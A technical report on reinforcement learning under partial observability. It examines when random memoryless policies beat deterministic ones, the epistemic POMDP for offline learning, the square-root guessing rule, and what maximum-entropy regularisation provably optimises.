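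Sinha and colleagues learn such policies with a periodic version of Q-learning, which keeps a separate table of values for each step of the cycle. They prove that the values converge if the learning rates shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation at every step of the cycle. As with ordinary Q-learning on observations, the limit depends on the behaviour policy. They also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy with full memory. The bound depends on how poorly the agent's input predicts its next reward and next input, and it does not shrink to zero as the cycle gets longer.

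The experiment used six states, two observations and two actions. The best deterministic policy had a return of 2.63 without a clock and 6.79 with a cycle of two. Periodic Q-learning found the 6.79 policy under one behaviour policy, but under two others it found policies with returns of only 1.06 and 0.53, below the 2.63 that ordinary Q-learning reached under the best of its own three behaviour policies. This dependence on the behaviour policy matters for offline learning, where the learner cannot choose how the data were collected. The experiment did not include random memoryless policies.

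### Learned random policies compared with memory

Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a modified version of the algorithm by Jaakkola and colleagues on four tasks. They adjusted the update so that each step always went in the right direction, and kept every action's probability at 0.02 or more during training. On the two-state problem, the algorithm started with action probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and moved close to the best policy, which chooses the two actions with equal probability.

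Their second task was a version of scissors-paper-stone with five options. The simulated opponent kept track of how often the learner had played each option and chose the best reply. A learner that always plays the same option eventually loses every round. The best random policy, which breaks even, plays stone and water a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 steps, every learned probability was within 0.01 of these values. Memory would still help because the opponent follows a fixed rule, so a learner that kept the same counts could predict each reply and beat it.

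The third task was a grid world with 11 locations and only six different observations. The agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves, and it earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a penalty cell and −0.04 for any other move. This is the only one of the four tasks for which Williams and Singh report a result for an agent with memory, an earlier method by Parr and Russell:

| Policy | Average reward per step |
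|---|---|
| Best deterministic memoryless | 0.024 |
| Learned random memoryless | 0.047 |
| Learned with memory | 0.12 |

Randomness nearly doubled the reward but closed only about a quarter of the gap between the deterministic policy and the one with memory.

In the fourth task, a dispatcher assigned arriving jobs to three servers, seeing only the type of each job. Each server was fastest at one type. The best deterministic policy sent every job to the server fastest at its type and placed 87% of jobs, while the learned random policy placed 95%. Half the jobs were of the first type, and they arrived faster than their server could finish them. The random policy sent about a quarter of these jobs to the least busy server instead. A dispatcher with a counter could do much the same by diverting every fourth job of this type, but Williams and Singh did not test one.

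### Whether randomness only replaces missing memory

These results support the objection that randomness is a poor substitute for memory, and that giving the agent memory is the better remedy. A comment under *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* suggests that "for unbounded agents facing the environment, a deterministic policy is always optimal", but that this might not be true for bounded agents. The theorem by Chatterjee and colleagues confirms the claim about unbounded agents. The usual reply is that real agents are bounded, and that memory requires substantial resources and is imperfect.

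Belief states are hard to update and plan with. Updating them requires the transition and emission probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Even with those probabilities, planning over beliefs can become unmanageable within a few steps. Exact methods represent the value of a belief by a set of linear functions. With |A| actions and |O| observations, a set of G functions can grow to |A| × G^|O| in one update. In Hauskrecht's test problem, a 20-room maze with six actions and eight observations, a single function could grow to 6 after one update and 10,077,696 after two. Many of these functions are redundant, but the three exact algorithms tried on the maze still failed to solve it.

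The table below shows how hard it is to decide whether any policy of a given kind can reach a target return. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) proved the results for random policies in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, for discounted problems with no time limit. They and Hauskrecht report the other results from earlier work. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of storage, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably many more.

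| Kind of policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, no observations | Easy: try each action in turn |
| Random, no observations | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Deterministic memoryless | NP-complete |
| Random memoryless | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Deterministic controller of limited size | NP-complete |
| Random controller of limited size | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Full history, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-hard |
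| Full history, discounted, no time limit | Undecidable: no algorithm solves every case |

"Limited size" means the number of memory states is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Deciding whether a random policy can reach the target may not be in NP, because the best action probabilities can involve square roots. Vlassis and colleagues show that this decision is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

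The table only partly supports the reply. Planning with full memory is much harder than planning with none, but by the table's measure, a deterministic controller with a few memory states is no harder to find than a random policy with no memory. So the difficulty of planning is a good reason not to track exact beliefs, but a weak reason to use no memory at all.

A better argument for randomness is that an agent's memory can be imperfect. Learning agents often use the last few observations or the internal state of a recurrent neural network instead of a belief. Sinha and colleagues note that these summaries generally leave out information that matters for predicting what comes next. Two situations that require different actions can therefore look the same to the agent, and randomness may then help, as it does for a small controller.

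Badings and colleagues describe randomising as a way to trade off memory size, and how much memory it saves depends on the goal. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that if the agent only needs some chance of reaching a target, a random memoryless policy is always enough, whereas a deterministic one may need memory that grows in proportion to the number of states. For example, an agent that presses keys at random has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a six-digit code, while a deterministic agent has to remember how far it has got. If the agent has to reach the target with probability 1, even a random policy may need a number of memory states that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

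## How a limited dataset leaves the environment partly hidden

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues introduced the epistemic POMDP, in which whatever the agent does not know about its environment becomes a hidden part of the state. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance events in the environment. They mainly study agents that train on a limited set of situations, such as mazes, and then face new ones, but note that the theory also applies to offline learning.

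### The epistemic POMDP

The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a prior P(M), which assigns a probability to each environment M that might be the real one.
2. Update the prior on the data D by Bayes' rule. The posterior P(M|D) is proportional to P(M) · P(D|M), where P(D|M) is the probability that environment M would produce these data.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
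4. Let the agent act in that environment and observe its state, but do not reveal which environment it is.

Suppose the delivery robot has a working position sensor but does not know which end of a corridor has the lift. The prior probability is 0.5 for each end. The data contain one report that the lift is on the left, and such reports are correct 90% of the time, so the posterior is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. In the epistemic POMDP, the lift is on the left in 90% of episodes and on the right in the rest, and the sensor gives the same readings in both cases.

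The hidden state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. After action a, the pair becomes (M, s′) with probability T_M(s′|s, a), the transition probability in environment M, and the reward is r_M(s, a). M stays fixed throughout an episode, whereas the hidden state in the two-state example changed after every correct action.

Proposition 5.1 of the paper concerns the expected return of a policy π in this problem. If J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in environment M, then

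J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The left-hand side is the return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right-hand side is the expected return at test time, averaged over the environments consistent with the data. They are equal because the epistemic POMDP samples each environment with its posterior probability. The equality holds for every policy, with or without memory, so the best policy in the epistemic POMDP is also Bayes-optimal at test time.

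The proposition holds only if the prior is right, meaning that the real environment can be treated as a random draw from the distribution P(M). Even then, the result is about an average. A robot that always goes left has the right policy in 90% of cases and never finds the lift in the others, and the proposition does not determine which case the real corridor is.

Researchers treated unknown environments as hidden states before the term "epistemic POMDP" existed. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) classes the epistemic POMDP as a kind of Bayes-adaptive MDP, a standard model in Bayesian reinforcement learning, with the emphasis on test-time performance. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues judge a policy by a single test episode, whereas most earlier researchers judged an agent by its rewards throughout online learning. An agent with only one episode has less time to benefit from exploring, so it should explore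 less.

### The version for offline learning

In offline learning, D is the fixed dataset. Ghosh and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, define the Bayesian objective for offline learning as

J_Bayes(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D)

This is again the return in an epistemic POMDP. In their example, which is much like the robot's, an agent starts in the middle of a chain of states and the exit is at one end or the other. If no recorded trajectory reaches either end, the data contain no information about where the exit is, so each possible location keeps its prior probability.

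Even a dataset that covers its recorded situations well leaves uncertainty if the agent will face new ones. In one experiment, the dataset includes every location in each training maze, but the agent still has to find its way through mazes it has never seen.

Ghosh and colleagues caution that the agent "always acts in an MDP", with nothing in the real environment hidden from it. The real environment therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. The epistemic POMDP describes the objective when the designer does not know which MDP the agent is in. Randomness can raise the average return over the possible environments, but it cannot beat the optimal policy in the real one.

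### Guessing the label of an image

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which an agent sees an image and must name its label. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again for the same image until a correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. The image determines the label, so the game is an MDP, and an agent that knew the correct labels would never need a second guess.

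After training on a limited set of images, the agent does not know how the environment labels the others. Each possible environment corresponds to a different labelling function that agrees with the training data. Ghosh (2021) points out, in a blog post also titled *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, that an image's label is not hidden if all these functions give it the same one. If they disagree, the agent needs a strategy that works well on average.

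Let p(y) be the posterior probability that the label is y, and let a memoryless agent guess y with probability π(y) at every step. If y is correct, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

To minimise this while keeping the probabilities π(y) equal to 1 in total, add λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

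−p(y)/π(y)² + λ = 0, so π(y) = √(p(y)/λ)

The best memoryless policy guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of p(y). This minimises the expected number of wrong guesses because each term p(y)/π(y) in that expectation is convex in π(y). The policy makes (Σ √p(y))² − 1 wrong guesses on average.

Suppose the label is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best memoryless policy guesses A with probability 0.75.

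| Policy | Wrong guesses if A is correct | Wrong guesses if B is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| In proportion to p: 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 | 1 |
| Uniform: 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root: 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.6 |
| A, then B (needs memory) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Guessing labels in proportion to p is no better than ignoring p. With n labels, all of them possible, both methods give n − 1 wrong guesses on average. An agent that guesses in proportion to p repeats the most probable label too often when that label is wrong.

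The square-root rule also appears in information theory and security screening. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits Sundaresan with showing that the square-root policy needs exp(H) guesses on average, where H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2, a variant of ordinary entropy. In this example exp(H) is 1.6, which is the 0.6 wrong guesses plus the correct one. Press derived the rule for security screening, in an abstract quoted by Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010). Screening people in proportion to their prior probability of being a threat is no more efficient than screening at random, because it repeatedly checks the same innocent people.

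### How many guesses are needed

If the agent has only one guess, and chooses A with probability q, it is wrong with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the agent should always choose A, which is wrong 10% of the time. The square-root policy would be wrong 30% of the time. Like the doctor choosing once between two drugs, the agent is uncertain but doesn't benefit from choosing randomly.

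Randomness begins to help only if the agent has enough guesses left to benefit from a change of label. Suppose an episode ends after at most H guesses, and the agent moves a very small probability ε from A to B. If A is correct, this adds about ε wrong guesses. If B is correct, always guessing A would give H wrong guesses, while choosing B at the first guess saves H of them, at the second H − 1, and so on. The expected saving is about ε · H(H + 1)/2. Moving away from certainty therefore helps if

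0.1 · H(H + 1)/2 > 0.9

This requires at least four guesses. If the agent were 99% sure of A, at least 14 would be needed. Acting deterministically can therefore be the best choice for a confident agent in a short episode, even though its belief may be wrong.

The benefit of randomness also depends on the observation staying the same between guesses. If the screen showed the number of guesses so far, a memoryless agent could choose A when the counter reads 0 and B when it reads 1, and this deterministic policy would do as well as remembering and eliminating wrong guesses. In the epistemic POMDP, several hidden states share an observation whenever several possible environments contain the same visible state, so this condition for randomness to help is easy to meet. Whether the agent also sees the same observation more than once in an episode depends on the task.

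### The experiment with clothing images

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues tested the game on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten categories. They trained on 10,000 images and stopped each episode after 20 steps. They compared DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q and picks the action with the highest estimate, with two variants. One takes DQN's first guess and, if that is wrong, guesses at random from then on. The other works by elimination, trying labels in decreasing order of confidence.

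All three performed equally well on the training images, where the first guess was enough. On new images, DQN had a lower return than the two variants. It either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. According to the paper, any method that models the game as an MDP will have this problem, because it will look for a deterministic memoryless policy.

The experiment shows the harm of repeating a mistake more clearly than the value of a memoryless random policy. The variant that guesses at random after a failure must remember that it failed, so it is not memoryless. A memoryless agent would have to randomise its first guess too, so it would sometimes misclassify an image that DQN gets right.

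A simple calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that, for every new image, the most likely of the ten labels has a probability of 0.8 and the other nine share the rest equally. With a limit of 20 guesses, the expected number of wrong guesses is:

| Policy | What it remembers | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely label | nothing | 4.0 |
| Best memoryless random policy | nothing | 3.1 |
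| Most likely label, then uniform guesses | whether it has failed | 1.8 |
| Elimination | which labels have failed | 1.0 |

The best memoryless policy here chooses the most likely label about 56% of the time. The square-root rule would choose it only 40% of the time, because it assumes unlimited guesses. Randomness alone reduces wrong guesses by 0.9 per image, while remembering only whether the first guess failed reduces them by 2.2. These figures depend on the assumed probabilities, but they illustrate why a method that outperforms DQN need not owe its advantage to memoryless randomness.

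### Where the posterior comes from

This report has so far taken the posterior over environments as given, but in offline learning the designer has to supply it, and the data only partly determine it. If two environments agree on every recorded state-action pair, the dataset is equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. The choice of prior therefore matters most for the parts of the environment that the dataset does not cover, which the epistemic POMDP is meant to handle.

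A prior can connect what the agent has seen to what it has not, for example by making similar images likely to have the same label. Few designers write down such a prior for a realistic environment. Ghosh and colleagues say that the posterior over dynamics and rewards "cannot be obtained with high fidelity in most applications of interest", and their algorithm approximates uncertainty about values instead. Older Bayesian methods kept a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that existing methods approximate the posterior over the transition dynamics directly.

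A common approximation is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data. Ni and colleagues, in their work on learning without explicit conservatism, give each of N models a probability of 1/N and measure uncertainty by how much the models' predictions differ. They illustrate this with a two-armed slot machine. The recorded player always pulled arm 0, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, so the data contain no information about arm 1. The models' predictions are close together for arm 0 but differ for arm 1, where the estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large.

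The dataset contains no pulls of arm 1, so the spread in the models' predictions for it must come from how they were built and trained. In effect, the ensemble acts as a prior. If every model had predicted a low payoff for arm 1, an agent trained on the ensemble would have had no reason to try it.

Errors in the posterior can remove the benefit of randomising. In the game with two labels, suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 but the agent believes they are 0.99 and 0.01. Under the square-root rule, it then guesses A with probability 0.91 and makes 1.09 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it ignored its beliefs and guessed uniformly. An agent that eliminates labels is less sensitive to the error and still makes only 0.1 wrong guesses on average, because it needs only the order of the probabilities.

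Proposition 5.1 is thus a firm result about a policy's average return under a stated prior. When applied to a neural network ensemble, it gives the average return across the ensemble's models, which may differ considerably from the return in the real environment. This difference weakens the case for any particular amount of randomness more than it weakens the general point that several environments are consistent with the data.

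### Averaging over environments or planning for the worst

The epistemic POMDP averages over the possible environments. Most offline algorithms are instead conservative, and Ni and colleagues describe the principle behind them as choosing the policy with the best return in the worst, or nearly the worst, environment consistent with the data. The two objectives are

Average: maximise E[J_M(π)] over the posterior

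Worst case: maximise the lowest J_M(π) over the possible environments

On the slot machine, a worst-case agent always pulls arm 0, because arm 1 might pay nothing. An agent with memory that maximises the average payoff can try arm 1 for a while, then keep pulling whichever arm seems better. If the payoff probability of arm 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that knew which arm was better would earn 0.625 per pull on average, compared with 0.5 from arm 0. The agent with memory gets only part of this gain, because it sometimes pulls the worse arm while finding out which is better.

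Ni and colleagues trained Bayesian agents and conservative agents, which were penalised for uncertainty, and tested them over 100 pulls. When arm 1 was worse than arm 0, the Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the conservative one because it sometimes pulled arm 1. When arm 1 was better, the Bayesian agent discovered this and earned more, while a heavily penalised agent stayed with arm 0. On larger benchmarks, their Bayesian method performed about as well as leading conservative algorithms overall, and did best when the data were of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage.

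The Bayesian agent's advantage on the slot machine comes from memory. If a memoryless agent pulls arm 1 with probability q, its expected reward per pull is linear in q, because one pull does not affect the next pull's reward. Mixing the arms is therefore no better on average than always pulling the arm with the higher expected reward, even though the environment is partly hidden and the agent faces the same choice 100 times. In the guessing game, however, a correct choice ends the episode and stops the losses, so even a small chance of choosing the less likely label can be valuable.

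Planning for the worst case can be a separate reason to act randomly. In the guessing game without a limit, the uniform policy makes one wrong guess on average whichever label is correct, while the square-root policy averages three if B is correct. A memoryless agent that plans for the worst case should therefore guess uniformly, however unlikely B is. With only one guess, guessing uniformly is wrong half the time whichever label is correct, while always guessing A is wrong every time if B is correct.

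Under this objective, even an agent with full memory can benefit from acting randomly. If it tries A and then B, its worst case is one wrong guess. If it tosses a coin to decide which label to try first, it makes half a wrong guess on average in either environment. This does not contradict the theorem that an agent with full memory doesn't need randomness, because the worst-case objective reintroduces an opponent by always evaluating the agent's policy in the environment least favourable to it. But if one action is tolerable in every possible environment, as arm 0 is on the slot machine, the worst-case agent may choose it every time.

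A justification based on average performance does not necessarily apply to conservative algorithms, because the same random policy may do well on average but badly on a conservative objective, or the reverse. Many offline methods combine elements of both objectives.

### When the possible environments agree

If one policy is optimal in every possible environment, the agent should follow it. No other policy has a higher return in any of these environments, so none can have a higher average or worst-case return. Learning which environment is real would not change what the agent does, and neither randomness nor memory can improve on the policy.

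In a workshop version of the 2021 paper, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues say that being optimal in every environment is in general also necessary for a deterministic policy to be Bayes-optimal. If the guessing game allows unlimited guesses, always choosing A has an infinite expected loss even if A is correct with probability 0.999, and they prove that a policy which is optimal in almost every environment can do worse than acting uniformly at random. The condition is not always necessary, however, because with a single guess, always choosing A is Bayes-optimal although it is wrong in some environments.

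The best policy may also be deterministic without being optimal in any single environment. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which would always work if it could interpret every map correctly, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. If the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should always choose the safer option of looking through the windows. Choosing at random between the two methods would lower its success rate.

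The workshop version states the link with randomness more carefully than the 2022 paper, which justifies it in one sentence. It says that the Bayes-optimal policy among memoryless policies is "in general stochastic", and connects this with earlier experiments in which stochastic regularisation improved performance in new situations. It also warns that entropy regularisation can fail badly in an epistemic POMDP.

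Only experiments can show how often the possible environments differ in a way that matters. On D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks, Ghosh and colleagues found that adapting during an episode brought only a relatively minor improvement. They suggest that these datasets generally do not leave an agent with several clearly different hypotheses to choose between. They also expect adapting to bring no gain over a cautious policy if the data contain no trips on a side street that might be faster. The slot-machine experiment shows that this depends on the prior, since the Bayesian agent benefited from an arm that nobody in the dataset had pulled.

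## What entropy regularisation optimises

How random the best memoryless policy is depends on the posterior over environments. An entropy regulariser rewards randomness itself without using this posterior, so it produces a random policy even when the agent knows everything about its environment. When the agent is uncertain about its environment, the regularised policy matches the best memoryless policy only for particular choices of the reward and the temperature α.

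### The objective and the Boltzmann policy

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · (r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)))]

where H(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the policy in state s. The agent collects the entropy bonus at every step, so it can also gain by moving to states where acting randomly costs little.

The simplest case is a single choice. Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper uses a slot machine with two arms, which pay 2 and 1. The agent maximises

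Σ π(a) · [Q(a) − α log π(a)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, the derivative for each action is zero when

Q(a) − α log π(a) − α − λ = 0

This makes log π(a) equal to Q(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action. The solution is the Boltzmann policy:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/α)

| α | Probability of the better arm | Expected reward | Entropy |
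|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 2.00 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.69 |

This problem is fully observable, and the best policy for reward alone always pulls the better arm. At α = 1 the agent gives up 0.27 of expected reward for an entropy bonus of 0.58. The policy depends only on the difference between the payoffs divided by the temperature α, so multiplying both payoffs by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten, and adding a constant to both has no effect on it.

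### Choices over several steps

If the agent uses the Boltzmann policy, the maximum of the one-step objective is α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α). For the slot machine at α = 1 this is 2.31, the sum of the reward and the bonus. The same formula gives the value of a state in a longer problem, where Q includes everything that follows:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Together these two lines are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of Q(s, a) over actions in place of the first line, and the soft version approaches it as α falls to zero.

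The difference appears when states offer different numbers of good actions. Suppose one door leads to a room with one action worth 5, and another leads to a room with ten actions worth 4 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, the first room has a soft value of 5 and the second has 4 + log 10 = 6.30, so the agent takes the second door 79% of the time. With α = 0.1, the second room's soft value is only 4.23, and the agent almost always takes the first door.

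The 79% can also be calculated from whole trajectories. Without random transitions or discounting, the agent follows each complete trajectory with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). Here one trajectory earns 5 and ten earn 4, so the probability of earning 4 is 10e⁴/(e⁵ + 10e⁴) ≈ 0.79. With random transitions, the policy comes as close to such a distribution as it can, measured by KL divergence, but may not match it.

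### Tasks with an unknown goal

A maximum-entropy policy does not maximise expected return, so in 2019 Eysenbach and Levine looked for a problem that it does solve. They found one that they call a meta-POMDP, in which the agent repeats an episode of an ordinary MDP until it reproduces a target trajectory. The agent does not know the target and has only a belief p(τ), the probability that trajectory τ is the target.

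If π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, the expected number of attempts is Σ p(τ)/π(τ). This is the formula from the guessing game with trajectories in place of labels, so the best policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to √p(τ).

The link with entropy comes from choosing a suitable reward. If a trajectory earns ½ log p(τ) in total and α is 1, a maximum-entropy agent follows it with probability proportional to exp(½ log p(τ)), which is √p(τ). The theorem therefore states that for every such problem there is a reward function whose maximum-entropy solution is also the solution to the meta-POMDP. It depends on several assumptions:

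- The agent learns nothing between attempts and uses the same policy in each one.
- It has as many attempts as it needs, and each costs the same.
- Only an exact match with the target trajectory counts as success.
- Some memoryless policy can produce trajectories in proportion to √p(τ).

The first assumption is a poor fit for the paper's motivating example, in which a physician tries to cure a patient's unknown illness in as few visits as possible. The physician is described as recommending another medication when the first one fails, but in the mathematics the physician draws from the same distribution at every visit and may prescribe the failed drug again. Eysenbach and Levine call the assumption "admittedly strong" and defend it for settings where a failure gives no information about the true task. However, a failed attempt always rules out at least the trajectory the agent just tried.

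The reward is also hard to construct. The proof turns ½ log p(τ) into rewards for single steps by setting each step's reward to the log-probability of that action under the best policy, plus a constant. A designer who could compute this reward would already have the policy. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the proof does not show how to obtain the reward, but reply that a maximum-entropy method always minimises regret in some meta-POMDP, even if nobody knows which. That is true, but the agent may face a different problem.

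A second theorem avoids this difficulty when the belief depends only on where the trajectory ends. The agent then receives no reward until the last step, when it receives half the log of the target trajectory's probability. A matching policy exists if the agent can reach any possible goal with certainty on the final step.

Success still means following one exact trajectory, which matters if some goals have more routes than others. Suppose a maze has two exits, each equally likely to be the right one, with one route to the first and nine equally long routes to the second. An agent that only has to reach the right exit should try each exit half the time and needs two attempts on average. The theorem's reward divides each exit's probability among its routes, and the resulting policy goes to the first exit a quarter of the time and needs 2.7 attempts. If both exits give the same reward, the agent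 chooses all ten routes equally often and needs 5.6.

Eysenbach and Levine tested the first theorem on ten random five-armed slot machines. Each machine had one target arm, and pulling an arm gave a reward of ½ log p plus random noise. The agent's average number of attempts converged to the minimum. This confirms the algebra, but the rewards were calculated from the belief, so the experiment does not show that a task's ordinary rewards would lead to the right amount of randomness.

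### The best guesser as a maximum-entropy policy

The guessing game makes the connection exact in one line. Suppose an agent maximises

E[log p(y)] + 2H(π)

where p(y) is the posterior probability of label y and the agent guesses y with probability π(y). This is the one-step problem with Q(y) = log p(y) and α = 2, so

π(y) ∝ exp(½ log p(y)) = √p(y)

The best memoryless guesser is therefore a maximum-entropy policy for this reward and this temperature. If the reward stays the same but α changes, the policy is no longer the best one. With probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and no limit on guesses:

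| α | Probability of guessing A | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | close to 1 | grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Very large | close to 0.50 | close to 1.0 |

At α = 1 the agent guesses in proportion to p, which psychologists call probability matching. Eysenbach and Levine cite evidence of it in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. They also cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the best option.

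Proposition B.3 of the 2021 paper by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues restates the result as an epistemic POMDP. The possible environments are those of the guessing game, so in environment k only action k is correct. The proposition compares this with a separate one-step problem in which action k pays r_k and the episode ends at once. The maximum-entropy policy for the one-step problem, with α = 1, is the best memoryless policy in the epistemic POMDP if there is no discounting and

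P(environment k | data) = exp(2r_k) / Σ exp(2r_j)

For example, with rewards of 2 and 1, the policy chooses the first action with probability 0.73. This is the best memoryless policy for an agent that believes the first environment is the real one with probability 0.88. If the rewards were 4 and 2, that belief would have to be 0.98 for the resulting policy to be the best one.

That example shows that the result is only a limited justification for entropy regularisation. An offline algorithm takes its rewards from the dataset, not from the logarithm of a posterior. Under the proposition, the algorithm's implied belief then depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward makes the agent act with more certainty, even though the data contain no new evidence about the environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues present the proposition as a special case.

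### Whether the 2019 paper supports the general claim

Ghosh and colleagues cite the 2019 paper to support the claim that stochastic policies are better than deterministic ones under partial observability, which the paper proves for one class of problems. In an environment without random transitions, a deterministic memoryless policy repeats the same trajectory forever, so with two or more possible targets, there is at least one it never reaches. A random policy that sometimes tries each target succeeds in a finite expected number of attempts.

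The proof does not extend to partial observability in general. It does not show that a doctor should randomise a single choice between two drugs, and it does not compare random policies with policies that remember failed attempts. Eysenbach and Levine write only that stochastic policies "may be optimal". Lecture slides from CMU similarly limit the optimality result to "certain types of partial observability".

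The two-state example of Singh and colleagues shows that a random memoryless policy can outperform every deterministic one. The 2019 paper adds a link between the best random policy and an entropy term. The fourth premise of the argument depends on this link, which holds only when the reward encodes the agent's uncertainty.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

The paper's other main theorem involves no hidden goal. An adversary sees the policy and then chooses the reward function from a fixed set, and the agent wants the highest return in the worst case. For α = 1, Eysenbach and Levine prove that

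E[Σ r(s, a)] + entropy = min over q of E[Σ (r(s, a) − log q(a|s))]

The adversary picks q, which can be any set of action probabilities. For a given policy π, the average of −log q(a|s) is lowest when q equals π, and that lowest value is the policy's entropy. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case return over this set of rewards.

Because −log q is never negative, every reward in the set is at least as high as the original. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge in an appendix that the alternative rewards are "easier". They also show that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the higher rewards don't make the guarantee empty. On the two-armed machine, subtracting log 2, or 0.69, from every reward in the set makes it include the original rewards. The adversary can then lower one arm's payoff only if it raises the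 other's. For example, it can change the payoffs from 2 and 1 to 1.41 and 2.61.

| Policy | Reward with original payoffs | Worst case in the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Boltzmann, α = 1 | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The Boltzmann policy has the best worst case, but it gives up 0.27 if the payoffs turn out to be the original ones. The theorem holds in a fully observed environment and doesn't depend on any belief about hidden facts. But it requires the set of possible rewards to have this particular shape, which comes from the definition of entropy, not from data.

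In the experiment, again on ten machines with five arms, the maximum-entropy agent converged to the best worst-case policy. It was compared with fictitious play, which alternates between finding the best policy for the average of past rewards and the worst reward for the average of past policies. Fictitious play failed unless it was also given the payoffs of arms it had not pulled.

### Changes in the environment

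Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended the result to altered transition probabilities, which they call dynamics. Suppose the designer cares about a positive reward r over T steps. The agent trains on a different reward:

r̄ = (1/T) · log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state

The theorem states that the lowest entropy-regularised return over a set of altered dynamics is at least T · exp(J(π; r̄)), where J is the ordinary maximum-entropy objective under the original dynamics. Another version applies to the return without the entropy term when an adversary alters both the rewards and the dynamics.

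The earlier theorem also applies to changes in dynamics, because they can be treated as changes in reward. The return under altered dynamics equals an average under the original dynamics, with each outcome weighted by how much more or less likely the alteration makes it. Taking logarithms turns this weight into an added term, so the adversary's choice of dynamics acts like a choice of reward.

The logarithm also makes the agent cautious. An even chance of a reward of 1 or 100 has an average of 50.5, but its average log reward is the same as that of a guaranteed 10. An agent trained on log r would therefore prefer a guaranteed 20, while an agent trained on r would take the gamble. The paper states explicitly that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The result relies on this pessimistic reward, and computing it requires knowing how random the transitions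 are, unless they are equally random everywhere.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, so a policy that maximises the bound may not have the highest worst-case return. The policy's total entropy over the episode sets a minimum size for the set of altered dynamics that the guarantee covers. A larger α therefore extends the guarantee to more environments, though the guaranteed return may be lower.

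In the experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then placed an obstacle in the way. The standard policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got round it. In a second task the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure looked for the most harmful hole position. When the hole moved only slightly, both policies almost always succeeded. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. In another test the researchers moved the puck during the episode, and only the agent with the largest α coped with the bigger disturbances.

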